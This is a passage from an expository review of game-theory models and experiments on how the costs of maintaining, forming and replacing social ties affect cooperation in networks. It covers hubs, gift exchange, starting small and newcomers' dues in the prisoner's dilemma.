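Lenient newcomers produced the most cooperation when selection was weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affected who became a role model, while cautious newcomers produced the most when selection was strong. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 8, a cooperator with a defecting partner loses 8 points. Under the weak selection tested, this loss lowers the cooperator's chance of becoming a role model by less than 1%, so finding cooperators matters more than avoiding defectors. Under strong selection, the same loss lowers that chance by more than half.

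Cooperation was lower when newcomers also treated having many ties as a sign that a candidate could be trusted, because a defector that gained a few ties by mistake then attracted more. The harm was greatest under strong selection. Partner choice can therefore speed up the collapse of cooperation if individuals judge one another by their number of ties. However, all newcomers in a run used the same threshold, so the study doesn't test whether choosiness would decline over time.

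Another possible safeguard is the time it takes to turn a stranger into a partner. In *Volatile social environments can favour investments in quality over quantity*, Aubier and Kokko (2022) modelled animals that share food, as vampire bats do, and inherit their readiness to deal with strangers. Each successful forager set aside a fixed amount for others, so those with more partners gave less to each. Animals that spread their help widely eventually built better networks, but took longer to do so. When death and other disruptions were common, many died before they benefited from their networks, and selection could favour animals with a few strong ties.

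A newborn in Akçay's model gets the full benefit of a random tie immediately. If partners instead had to build trust over months, the delay would work like a formation cost and might keep p_r low. Aubier and Kokko's model cannot show whether this would protect cooperators, because none of its animals can cheat.

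## When the cost of ties harms cooperators

In the models described so far, a maintenance cost helps cooperators by changing who has ties to whom, either by keeping the network sparse or by giving players a reason to drop defectors. If players can't add or cut ties, the cost has neither effect, and they incur it on every tie they have. This makes no difference to cooperation when everyone has the same number of ties, but it can undermine cooperation in a network with hubs.

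### When a cost changes nothing

When everyone has the same degree, a uniform cost per tie works like the uniform change in payoffs discussed earlier and doesn't change the payoff gap between any two players. If two players each have four ties and earn totals of 3 and 2 per period, a cost of 0.5 per tie reduces these totals to 1 and 0, so the gap is still 1.

Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, derive the general rule. If player *i* has *k*ᵢ ties and player *j* has *k*ⱼ, subtracting a cost *h* from the payoff of every tie changes *j*'s lead over *i* by

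−*h*(*k*ⱼ − *k*ᵢ).

The difference in tie costs between *i* and *j* is zero when they have the same degree. When *j* has 40 ties and *i* has four, *j* loses 36*h* relative to *i*, and this loss can easily determine which of them copies the other.

### Why hubs spread cooperation when ties are free

In the simulations below, R is 1 and both S and P are zero, so players earn only from partners who cooperate. Suppose T is 1.4 and half of everyone's partners cooperate. When ties are free, a hub cooperator with 40 ties earns 20. With four ties, a cooperator earns 2 and a defector earns 2.8. The hub earns less per tie than the defector but plays ten times as many games, so players who compare total earnings copy the hub.

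A defecting hub earns even more at first, 28 in this example, so its partners copy it too. But the hub loses 1.4 each time a partner switches to defection. Once only one of its 40 partners still cooperates, the hub earns 1.4, and any partner with two cooperating partners of its own earns more. The hub is then likely to copy someone else. A cooperating hub gains as its partners copy it, and earns 40 once they all cooperate. Hubs therefore tend to settle on cooperation and spread it to the players around them.

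In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) uses this to explain why earlier studies found more cooperation in networks with hubs than in networks where everyone has the same number of ties. Masuda adds that ties between hubs help because they let cooperating hubs support one another.

Hubs don't guarantee cooperation. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) compared networks with the same list of degrees but different ties between players, and found that levels of cooperation could differ sharply. In one network, a direct tie between two hubs made cooperation more vulnerable to defection, the opposite of the effect Masuda describes.

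### How a cost reverses the order

A hub's payoff falls by *h* for each of its ties. In the example, a cooperator with 40 ties earns 20 − 40*h* and one with four ties earns 2 − 4*h*.

| Cost per tie, *h* | Cooperator with 40 ties | Cooperator with 4 ties | Defector with 4 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | −10 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −20 | −2 | −1.2 |

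The hub's payoff falls below the defector's at a cost of about 0.48 and below the other cooperator's at 0.5. Above both costs, the hub looks like the least successful player in its neighbourhood, so it is likely to copy a partner with few ties, who may well be a defector.

The cost at which ties start to harm cooperators depends on how many players cooperate. If a share *x* of a cooperator's *k* partners cooperate, it earns *k*(*x* − *h*), so more ties help only while the cost per tie, *h*, is below *x*. At a cost of 0.4, a hub with 40 partners earns 4 when half of them cooperate but −4 when only 30% do. A temporary fall in cooperation can therefore erase the hubs' lead, leaving other players without their most successful cooperators to imitate. At a cost of 1, even a hub whose partners all cooperate earns nothing.

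This reversal requires a cost that grows with the number of ties. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* examines a different cost, the contribution that cooperators make to their partners. In its simulations, cooperators on networks with hubs did much better when each divided one fixed contribution among all its partners than when each made a full contribution to every partner. When the contribution is fixed, a cooperating hub contributes no more in total than any other cooperator.

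### Masuda's three ranges of cost

Masuda tested the effect of tie costs with 5,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. In one type of network, everyone had eight randomly chosen partners. The other was a Barabási–Albert network, which a program builds by adding players one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to link to players who already have many ties. This produces a few hubs and many players with few ties. Players again averaged eight ties.

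In each generation, each player compared its total earnings with those of one randomly chosen partner. If the partner had earned more, the player copied the partner's strategy with a probability that rose with the difference. Masuda ran the simulation for 5,000 generations and averaged the share of cooperators over the last 200.

The cost had no effect when everyone had eight ties. In the network with hubs, it produced three ranges with approximate boundaries.

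| Cost per tie | Who spreads their behaviour | Effect of hubs on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Hubs | More cooperation than with equal degrees |
| 0.24 to 2 | Players with few ties | The advantage shrinks and is gone at a cost of 1 |
| Above 2 | Players with few ties, very slowly | Cooperation stays near its starting level for a long time |

Masuda found that, with the temptation payoff T at 1.5, hubs lost their leading role when a tie cost more than 0.24. That is about a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 1. Below 0.24, players with more ties earned more on average, and hubs changed their behaviour less often than other players. Above 0.24, both patterns reversed.

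The advantage for cooperation disappeared gradually as the cost rose. At a cost of 0.3, the network with hubs still had more cooperators than the equal-degree network if T was 1.4 or lower. At 0.6, it did so only if T was 1.1 or lower.

At costs above 2, about half the players were still cooperating after 5,000 generations, whatever the value of T. Half was also the starting level, so this does not show a recovery. Players with few ties lose the least at such costs, so they rarely see a partner worth copying, and some kept their original behaviour for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually. The lack of any effect from T supports this, since a stronger temptation to defect should matter in a population that has settled.

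Masuda found a similar pattern in the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other clear it, but would clear it alone rather than stay stuck. Hubs increased cooperation only when ties were nearly free or players were paid to have them. A moderate cost reduced cooperation less than in the prisoner's dilemma, presumably because a snowdrift player surrounded by defectors has good reason to cooperate.

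### A sudden fall in cooperation

*Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* examined the same payoffs on a similar network, with 10,000 players and an average degree of four. The researchers ran the simulations for 100,000 rounds before measuring cooperation, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of T and cost.

When T was 1.1, almost everyone cooperated if ties cost less than about 0.58. Just above that cost, cooperation dropped abruptly to a much lower level, where cooperators and defectors coexisted. This critical cost was lower when T was higher.

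The researchers also calculated the threshold with a pair approximation, a set of equations that tracks the share of cooperators and the share of ties that join two cooperators, rather than every player. At this value of T, the equations gave a threshold of 0.590, close to the simulated value. But they overestimated the fall in cooperation, predicting almost total defection above the threshold, whereas many cooperators survived in the simulations.

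Near the threshold, populations repeatedly switched between nearly full cooperation and the mixed state, so an average of 60% cooperation could describe a population that is rarely at 60%. The study attributes the switching to hubs. Each time players revise their behaviour, they have a one-in-1,000 chance of ignoring their partners' success and doing the opposite of what they did before. When a cooperating hub does this, it can start a crash in cooperation, as in the simulations of Hanaki and colleagues.

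The time between switches didn't depend on population size, probably because one well-placed hub can start a change in a large network as well as in a small one. In many physical systems with two stable states, such as a magnet, a larger system takes longer to switch. Larger populations did switch over a narrower range of costs, so the fall became sharper.

Even below the threshold, cooperation often declined at first, as the partners of defecting hubs switched to defection. It recovered once those hubs had few cooperators left to exploit.

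The figures of 0.24 and 0.58 from the two studies measure different things, so they should not be read as the same critical cost in two kinds of population. Masuda's 0.24 is the cost at which having many ties stops being an advantage, whereas 0.58 is the cost at which the long-run level of cooperation collapses. The studies also differ in their values of T, average degrees and simulation lengths.

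The copying rules also differ greatly. Suppose a player with four ties earns 0.36 less than a partner with 40, and T is 1.1. Under Masuda's rule, which divides the difference by the larger degree and by T, the player copies the partner less than 1% of the time. In the later study, the player copies the partner almost every time. Masuda's players also make no random errors, so defectors never appear in a network where everyone cooperates.

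It is fairer to compare the models at the same T. At T = 1.1, hubs in Masuda's model stopped helping cooperation at a cost of around 0.6, which is close to 0.58. The models differ in so many other ways that the match could be a coincidence, but the two results don't conflict.

### Total or average earnings

Both studies assume that players compare total earnings. If they compared average earnings per tie, a cooperator would average *x* − *h* per tie whether it had four ties or 40. The cost would lower everyone's average equally and would not affect who copies whom. But hubs would have no advantage even when ties are free, so the cost could not remove it.

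Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, compare total and average earnings in a very large star network, where all ties are with one central player. They assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom players copy. With total earnings, evolution favours cooperators if the benefit of helping is more than three times its cost, but with average earnings it never does, however large the benefit.

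They point out that the two methods also describe different situations. With totals, everyone plays the same game, but hubs play it more often. With averages, the stakes depend on a player's position. In a star with 100 outer players, one act of help counts in full toward an outer player's average but only a hundredth as much toward the centre's.

Luthi and colleagues prefer total payoffs to average payoffs because people with many ties have managed to form and keep them, and may well benefit from this. They also see two arguments for averages. Someone with many ties probably spends less time on each, and averaging roughly accounts for the cost of maintaining ties. The second argument holds only when that cost is at the point of reversal. Averaging makes a hub exactly as successful as a cooperator with few ties and the same share of cooperating partners, whereas a maintenance cost above the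 point of reversal leaves the hub worse off.

Limited time could make hubs more vulnerable to a maintenance cost. Maciejewski and colleagues note that a hub may be unable to interact with all its partners before it or one of them next revises its behaviour. Suppose the hub with 40 ties has time for only ten interactions, half of them with cooperators, but still bears the cost of all 40 ties. It earns 5 − 40*h*, compared with 2 − 4*h* for the cooperator with four ties, so it falls behind once *h* exceeds about 0.08 instead of 0.5.

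For natural selection, total payoffs seem a better assumption than averages, because the number of offspring an animal has depends on all the food and help it gets. For people, the better assumption depends on what they notice about others. A neighbour's house and car reflect total earnings, while someone choosing a line of business might care more about the return on each customer. The choice between totals and averages also matters less in dense networks. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) found that as average degree rose, cooperation fell when players compared totals and rose when they compared averages, which brought the results closer together.

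When a model uses total payoffs, adding a constant to every payoff or subtracting one can change the outcome, so the payoffs must be specified exactly. Luthi and colleagues showed this in the snowdrift game. When they lowered every payoff by 1, networks with hubs produced less cooperation than a regular grid. When they raised every payoff by 1, these networks did little better than random ones, and the results varied widely between runs. A likely reason is that two defectors now earned 1 each, so a defecting hub kept a high total even after all its partners had copied it. Masuda, however, reports that hubs still favoured cooperation when players received a benefit for each tie, so the size of the benefit may matter.

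Luthi and colleagues propose subtracting from each payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma. Hubs can still earn more than others under this method, and they raised cooperation in the simulations, though by less than with ordinary total payoffs. But a cost per tie lowers the payoff and the guaranteed amount equally, so the subtraction cancels it out. The method is useful for comparing games, but it cannot show the effect of a real maintenance cost.

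### Whether people copy hubs

The models also assume that people copy those who earn more. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) tested whether hubs increase cooperation among 1,229 final-year students from 42 Spanish high schools. They placed 625 students on a grid where everyone had four partners, and 604 in a network where students had between two and 16. Each round, students chose one action to use with all their partners. Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting on a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. Ties were free, which is when the models predict the greatest benefit from hubs.

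Cooperation started at around 60% in both networks and fell to around 30% over 51 rounds. Students with more ties did not clearly cooperate more or less than others. Their choices depended on their own and their partners' last moves, and differences in earnings didn't predict those choices. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already used a model built on this kind of behaviour to predict that the network would make no difference.

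The experiment is weaker evidence against the hub effect than it appears, because the students saw their partners' earnings per tie, not in total. A hub with eight cooperating partners out of 16 appeared to earn 3.5, the same as a cooperator with one cooperating partner out of two. The display therefore hid the higher total earnings that are supposed to make hubs worth copying. There were also few hubs, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

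Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, object that the Spanish researchers ran each network only once and so had just two independent observations. In their own experiments, they arranged people in a ring, each with the same number of partners. Cooperation remained stable when the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping one partner exceeded the number of partners. It declined when the ratio was lower, or when Rand and colleagues reshuffled everyone's position each round.

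Everyone on the ring has the same number of ties, so a cost per tie would change nothing if people only compared themselves with their neighbours. But Rand and colleagues suggest that people may instead cooperate as long as it leaves them no worse off than not playing. In one version, a cooperator paid a total of 20 points to help two partners and received 60 from each partner who cooperated, so a cooperator with one cooperating partner came out 40 points ahead. If each tie also cost 25 points, that person would be 10 points behind and might stop cooperating. A uniform cost could therefore affect people even where it has no effect on simulated players.

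Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested copying more directly. They had 144 people play on small grids with four partners each, and showed only some of them their partners' total earnings for the round. Those who saw the totals copied more successful partners, especially when the difference was large. This did not increase cooperation, which fell to 30–40% in both groups even though the payoffs met the condition of Rand and colleagues. Defectors earned more than cooperators, so people who copied successful partners were mostly copying defection.

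People therefore seem to copy high earners when they can see total earnings, which is one of the two conditions the hub effect needs. The other is a network in which some players have many more ties than others, but the participants on these grids all had the same number.

Hubs can also influence people without being copied. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The researchers identified the six responders in each group of 48 who insisted most on fair offers. When they gave these six people seven partners each and the other responders three, average offers rose to 47.9, where 50 is an equal split. Offers were lower when these six had few partners or when everyone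 had four.

The proposers raised their offers because the hubs kept rejecting low ones, without needing to know or admire what the hubs earned. A tie cost that made hubs poorer would probably not weaken this influence, as long as they kept their ties and kept rejecting unfair offers.

### What changes when players can leave

In Masuda's model, the cost of ties harms cooperators because players cannot end the ties that incur it. At a cost of 0.6, the cooperator with 40 ties gains 0.4 from each of its 20 cooperating partners and loses 0.6 on each of the 20 defectors, for a total of −4. If it could cut its ties to the defectors, it would earn 8. The cooperator with four ties would earn 0.8 after doing the same, and a defector would lose all its partners and earn nothing. The hub would again be the most successful player in view, this time with the help of the cost.

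In models where costs remove ties, the cost changes which partnerships exist before players compare their earnings. On a fixed network, it changes only the comparison, lowering earnings most for the players with the most ties. Masuda notes that, at the highest costs, players who could leave would cut all their ties. The fixed-network result is therefore most relevant where people have to deal with one another whether or not they benefit, and Masuda suggests environmental problems and political conflicts as examples. Two countries that share a river, for instance, remain neighbours even if they refuse to cooperate over it.

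## The cost of starting again with a new partner

Players on a fixed network can never leave a partner, while in many models of partner choice they can leave and start again at no cost. In most real partnerships, people can leave but face a one-off cost, F, for each new partnership, such as a joining fee, the expense of moving, or the hours it takes to get to know someone.

Players who cheat and move on incur this formation cost, F, but so do players who leave because their partners cheated them. A higher F discourages both groups from leaving.

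The examples below use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a common choice for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also use a discount factor, δ, which is the value a player places on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose everyone cooperates, and anyone whose partner defects leaves at once. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 per period. A player who defects once gets 5 and loses its partner. In the next period it pays the link-formation cost F to start again with another cooperator, who knows nothing about its past, and then gets 3 per period.

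Cheating therefore brings a gain of T − R now and a cost of F one period later, which is worth δF today. It does not pay if

F ≥ (T − R)/δ.

With these payoffs and a δ of 0.9, F has to be at least 2.22. If F is 1, a player does better by cheating every partner, because it gets 5 in the first period and 4 in each later one after subtracting F.

In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) use a more general model and derive the same amount for the loss that new partners must bear to sustain full cooperation. A player who never cheats bears this loss once, so in this example the value of a lifetime of cooperation falls from 30 to about 27.8.

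### When leaving stops paying

Now suppose a player is stuck in mutual defection and gets 1 per period. It can pay F for a new partner, who will be a cooperator with probability *x*. A cooperator would raise its payoff from 1 to 3 for good, which is worth (R − P)/(1 − δ), or 20. Another defector would leave it where it was, minus the fee. It therefore leaves only if

*x*(R − P)/(1 − δ) > F.

| Chance that a new partner cooperates, *x* | F must be below this for the player to leave | Values of F that stop cheating but still let players leave |
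|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.22 to 10 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.22 to 5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | None |

When players are more patient, a wider range of fees will stop cheating without deterring players from leaving a partner. When δ is 0.99, F needs to be only 2.02 to stop cheating, and players will pay up to 200*x* to leave. When δ is 0.5, F needs to be 4 to stop cheating, but players will pay less than 4*x* to leave, so no fee meets both conditions.

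The last column is only a rough guide, because the two inequalities describe different populations. The condition for cheating assumes that every new partner cooperates. If many don't, a cheat may end up with a defector, so a smaller fee is enough to deter cheating.

The condition for leaving allows the player to draw a new partner only once. Allowing more draws doesn't change the threshold, because another draw yields no net gain there, but it raises the gain from leaving when F is lower. The condition also leaves out the period in which a cooperator discovers that its new partner defects. The cooperator gets 0 instead of 1 in that period, and including this loss lowers the threshold from 10 to 9.5 when *x* is 0.5, and from 2 to 1.1 when *x* is 0.1.

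Both calculations assume that partnerships last until someone leaves and that nobody defects by mistake. If partnerships also end by accident, through illness or a move, innocent players incur the cost F after each accident. A cheated player also incurs F if it finds a new partner.

The chance of finding a cooperator is also usually lower than the share of cooperators in the population. In *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers, 2011), defectors lose all their partners every period and have to look for new ones, while cooperators gradually build lasting ties and search less. Suppose 80% of a population cooperates, but cooperators look for a partner in only one period out of ten and defectors in every period. Cooperators then make up just 29% of those looking, and the highest fee a player would pay to leave falls from 16 to 5.7.

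The model has no fee for forming ties. A player can propose a fixed number of ties at any time, but has to wait for others to propose any beyond that. Cheating hurts the player because it loses the ties it has accumulated, and replacing them takes time.

### Gifts at the start of a relationship

A custom can create a starting cost where none exists. *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997) proposes that this is one reason people exchange gifts at the start of a relationship. Someone who stays with one partner gives once, whereas someone who cheats and moves on has to give again each time.

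Corbett (2008), in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, restates their condition on the size of the gift, *g*. In the notation used here, with δ as the chance that a partnership survives to the next period, it is

(T − R)/δ < *g* < (R − P)/(1 − δ).

The gift must cost at least as much as the fee that stops cheating. It can't cost more than the whole gain from a lifetime of cooperation instead of defection, because nobody would give more than that, even to a partner who was certain to cooperate. With the payoffs above, the gift has to cost between 2.22 and 20.

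Exchanging gifts deters cheating only to the extent that the gifts cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient. If two people exchange gifts that each cost 10 and are worth 10 to the other, neither has lost anything, and a cheat can do the same with the next partner. Carmichael and Macleod point out that the institution of gift exchange is useful even though the gifts themselves are useless.

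The gift also has to lose its value quickly. Corbett describes "parasite recyclers", who give a gift, defect, leave, and then pass on the gift they received. They have to buy only one gift in their lives, so they could take over a population of honest givers. Flowers and dinners prevent this better than jewellery does.

Corbett simulated the theory with 100 agents over 30 generations of ten rounds each. After each generation, 40% of new agents copied their parents, 55% copied the strategy that had earned the most, and the rest got a random strategy. "Clubbies" cooperated if they received a large enough gift and stayed with partners who cooperated in return. Parasites gave the gift, defected and left.

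The payoff was 10 for mutual cooperation, 19 for cheating a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, and partnerships had a 75% chance of surviving each round. According to the theory, the gift must then be between 12 and 36, and Corbett used 13 in the main simulations. Without gifts, clubbies had no way to recognize one another, so every agent defected in every round. Corbett concludes that gifts can make cooperation possible.

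Gifts may also reassure partners who don't intend to cheat. Quillien (2020) modelled relationships that can collapse because each partner doubts that the other will stay and so becomes more likely to leave. In that model, costly gifts can evolve as a signal of commitment.

### Waiting and starting small

Time without a partner can deter cheating in place of a gift. Ghosh and Ray include a model in which a single player finds a new partner with probability *a* each period and earns nothing until then. Under their condition, cheating does not pay with the payoffs above if *a* is at most 0.56. At that rate, the search delays a new partnership by an average of 0.8 periods. The discounted loss is again 2.22.

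New partners can create the same loss by cooperating little or not at all at first, and more fully later. Ghosh and Ray (1996) and Kranton (1996) studied this in populations where a player who leaves can always find someone new. In *The formation of cooperative relationships*, Kranton calls the low initial payoffs a "bond".

Ghosh and Ray's later paper shows how to make the poor start as short as possible. With the payoffs above, new partners defect in the first period and get 1 each. In the second they cooperate at about 88% of full stakes and get 2.75, and from the third on they cooperate fully and get 3. Compared with full cooperation from the start, each loses 2 in the first period and 0.25 in the second, or 2.22 in total after discounting.

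A player who cheats in a mature partnership has to start again with a new partner, and payoffs are low at the start of a partnership. This deters cheating without a gift or fee, but the population loses as much at the start of each partnership as it would with the smallest gift that deters cheating.

Some evidence suggests that businesses behave this way where courts are weak. Ghosh and Ray cite a study of moneylenders in Pakistan who gave new clients small "testing loans", and research that found better terms in longer business relationships in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar. Kenyan rose exporters who could not fill all their orders during political violence cut deliveries less to longer-standing clients. These patterns fit the theory, but they would also appear if lenders and traders were simply learning whom they could trust.

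### Why a new pair might skip the cost

The main objection to gifts and slow starts is that each new pair has a reason to skip them. Suppose everyone else exchanges gifts that cost 2.22. Two new partners who agree to skip the gifts save 2.22 each, and neither has more reason to cheat than if they had exchanged them, because finding another partner would still mean giving a gift. But if every pair skips the gifts, cheating becomes worthwhile again.

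Kranton replies that partners lose this incentive if each is unsure enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray make a similar argument with two types of player. Patient players have a high δ, while myopic ones care only about the current period and always defect. A patient player who meets a stranger has their own reason to start small, because the stranger may be myopic.

Myopic players also deter patient players from cheating, because a patient player who cheats and loses its partner may meet several myopic ones before it finds another patient one. Ghosh and Ray therefore conclude that myopic players, who habitually cheat, can make cooperation possible among everyone else.

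The table shows the results of applying their conditions to the payoffs above, with δ = 0.9 and no fee for a new partner. Partners can scale the stakes of the game up or down, and at zero stakes both get 1 whatever they do.

| Share of patient players among those looking | What two new partners choose in the first period |
|---|---|
| Below about 33% | A token stake, to reveal a myopic partner |
| About 33% to 40% | Full stakes |
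| About 40% to 60% | Reduced stakes, for example 86% if half are patient |
| Above about 60% | No lasting arrangement exists |

When few players are patient, cooperating with a stranger loses more than it gains on average, so patient players test each other with almost nothing at stake. When more players are patient, starting at full stakes is worth the risk, and finding another patient partner still takes long enough to deter cheating. When even more are patient, a patient player would gain by cheating a stranger at full stakes, so new partners have to start with lower stakes.

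When more than about 60% of people are trustworthy, a player who cheats can replace its partner too easily. A longer period of low stakes would solve this, but any two new partners would again want to skip it. The reply therefore supports slow starts only where enough people are untrustworthy.

Ghosh and Ray prove that where such an arrangement exists, two partners pursuing their own interests choose the one that is also best for the patient players as a whole. In Watson's (1999) *Starting small and renegotiation*, partners can also renegotiate. They are uncertain about each other and set the stakes jointly, and a strong condition on renegotiation selects an equilibrium in which they start small.

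The objection does not apply to costs that partners cannot agree to waive, such as the months they spent finding each other. An expensive dinner, by contrast, is a cost they could agree to skip.

### Newcomers' dues

Changing partners is easier still when people can change their names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies online communities where a new identity costs nothing. Players meet a random partner each period and see the full record of that partner's current identity, but they cannot tell a genuine newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

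One proposal is for newcomers to put up with bad treatment at first. When a newcomer meets an established player, or veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. A newcomer that follows the rules during this period then becomes a veteran. Veterans cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick set R at 1, T at 2, S at −1 and P at 0. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each period, veterans in a large population have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. In its first period, a newcomer then expects to earn 1.11 less than a veteran. This difference equals (T − R)/δ, where δ, the chance of remaining in the community, is 0.9.

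Dues waste less than a useless gift because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses. The newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 and the veteran gets 2 instead of 1, so their combined payoff falls by 1. When a tenth of players leave each period, average payoffs are about 5% lower than under full cooperation.

The objection that players could skip the cost is also weaker against this arrangement than against gifts. A veteran who treats a newcomer well gives up a point, and because the record is public, others can punish the veteran for breaking the rule.

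The loss still falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. A community could avoid it by treating newcomers well unless someone cheated in the previous period, but in a large community someone nearly always presses the wrong key or causes trouble for fun. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but never disappear, no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than dues do.

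Dues take many forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick suggest that eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. When people traded *Magic* game cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send cards first.

An entry fee could replace dues and waste nothing if the community shared out the proceeds, but people might then stay just to collect their share. A fee that the community does not return creates a different problem, because some people value money more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 and a wealthy player feels only a hundredth of any fee. Deterring that player from cheating takes a fee of at least 111, but a poor player won't pay more than 10 to join.

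"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends a certificate that gives each person a single pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks that nobody gets two, and encryption prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. A cheat then can't start again as a trusted newcomer, and honest newcomers face no starting cost. Players no longer need that cost to keep them honest, because a cheat's record stays with the cheat.

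### Slow replacement in an evolving population

Players in these economic models weigh a gain today against a cost tomorrow. Players in evolutionary models of partner switching usually don't look ahead, so a starting cost can affect them only through the ties they have and the payoffs that influence whose strategies others copy.

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, charge nothing for a new tie, but forming one takes time. Two unconnected players form a tie at rate *f*, and an existing tie breaks at a rate that depends on who its partners are. In the long run, a possible tie exists for this share of the time:

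*f* / (*f* + rate of breaking).

In the main example, ties form at a rate *f* of 0.16. They break at a rate of 0.1 between two cooperators and 0.8 between a cooperator and a defector. At any time, therefore, about 62% of the possible ties between cooperators exist, compared with 17% of those between a cooperator and a defector. Helping costs 0.5 per partner and gives the partner 1.

If ties change much faster than behaviour, the population behaves as if everyone played everyone else, but with each payoff multiplied by the share of time that the tie exists. Let *r* be the proportion by which cooperator-defector ties are rarer than ties between cooperators, here 0.73. When *r* exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, like the stag hunt. Cooperation then spreads if enough players cooperate at the start, in this example a little over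 a third.

The rate *f* is the closest equivalent to a starting cost, since a lower rate means a longer wait for a new partner. The table shows the effect of changing only *f* in the example.

| Rate of forming ties, *f* | *r* | Cooperators needed at the start | Share of possible ties between cooperators that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.83 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.16 | 0.73 | 37% | 62% |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 66% | 78% |
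| 1 | 0.39 | Cooperation cannot spread | 91% |

Slow partner replacement helps cooperators because defectors need new partners more often. When players form ties very quickly, a defector regains partners almost as fast as it loses them. But slow replacement also leaves cooperators with fewer partners, so a population of cooperators earns much less when ties form at a rate of 0.04 than at 0.36.

The result depends on the assumption that ties to defectors break faster than other ties. If a fee made cooperators slower to leave defectors, the breaking rate would fall from 0.8, and so would *r*. When *f* is 0.16, *r* drops below the required 0.5 once the breaking rate is less than 0.36.

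### When the person who leaves has to pay

In the model of Santos and colleagues, described earlier, redirecting a tie away from a defector costs nothing. Because the total number of ties is fixed, a defector that loses a partner this way cannot add a new tie to replace the lost one.

Speed and bargaining power limit partner switching. Speed is measured by *W*, the ratio of tie changes to behaviour changes. When players averaged 30 ties, *W* had to exceed about 4 for cooperation to spread. Near that value, the few surviving cooperators attracted so many ties that they became hubs.

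Bargaining power matters because a partner who wants to keep a tie can resist ending it. Santos and colleagues let the higher earner get their way more often, which favours the defector. If R is 1, T is 2, S is −1 and P is 0, and each player has 30 ties, half of them to cooperators, a cooperator earns 0 and a defector earns 30. Earnings had little influence in the main simulations, so the cooperator would manage to leave the defector 46% of the time. If earnings counted 20 times as much, it would manage to leave less than 5% of the time. When Santos and colleagues made earnings matter less in decisions about ties, cooperation survived greater temptation to defect.

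A one-off fee for redirecting a tie would fall mainly on cooperators here, although they redirect ties only when a partner has defected. The defector would pay nothing for losing the tie. If the fee also made players redirect less often, *W* could fall below the level that cooperation needs.

*The prisoner's dilemma game model with reconnection-cost in adaptive network* (2018) adds a cost, *h*, for players who change neighbours. When the temptation payoff T was small, a higher probability of reconnecting led to more cooperators, but when T was larger it led to fewer. The cost *h* had almost no effect on how many neighbours players had. This is weak evidence about its effect on cooperation, because *h* could keep more cooperators tied to defectors without changing the number of neighbours.

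The study also found fewer cooperators where more players changed partners. But players have more reasons to switch when many others defect, so this finding doesn't mean that switching harms cooperation.

In *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016) let players on a grid replace partners either for free or at a cost. Local players find new partners only nearby, at no cost, while global players search the whole population and incur a one-off cost for each new partner. Players copy both the behaviour and the search range of successful partners. When two players compare earnings, the program subtracts any search costs and then resets those costs to zero.

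When everyone had to search locally, cooperation rose for a while but did not last. Players could have at most 24 partners, so no cooperator could become a large hub. When players could also search globally, cooperation survived under many conditions, even though cooperators had to pay for distant partners.

The fee affected which cooperators did best. Global cooperators did well when players changed partners often and the cost of cooperating was low relative to its benefit. When that cost was higher, they found too few good partners to recover their search costs, and local cooperators did better. In some runs, global cooperators first drove out defectors, and then local cooperators replaced the global ones because they got the benefit of a cooperative population without paying the fee.

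The fee did not reliably stop defectors from moving on. When players changed partners slowly and cooperating was expensive, defectors who searched globally took over. Even where cooperation survived, they often outnumbered defectors who stayed local. A defector that pays once to reach a distant cooperator can exploit it for many rounds if the cooperator is slow to leave.

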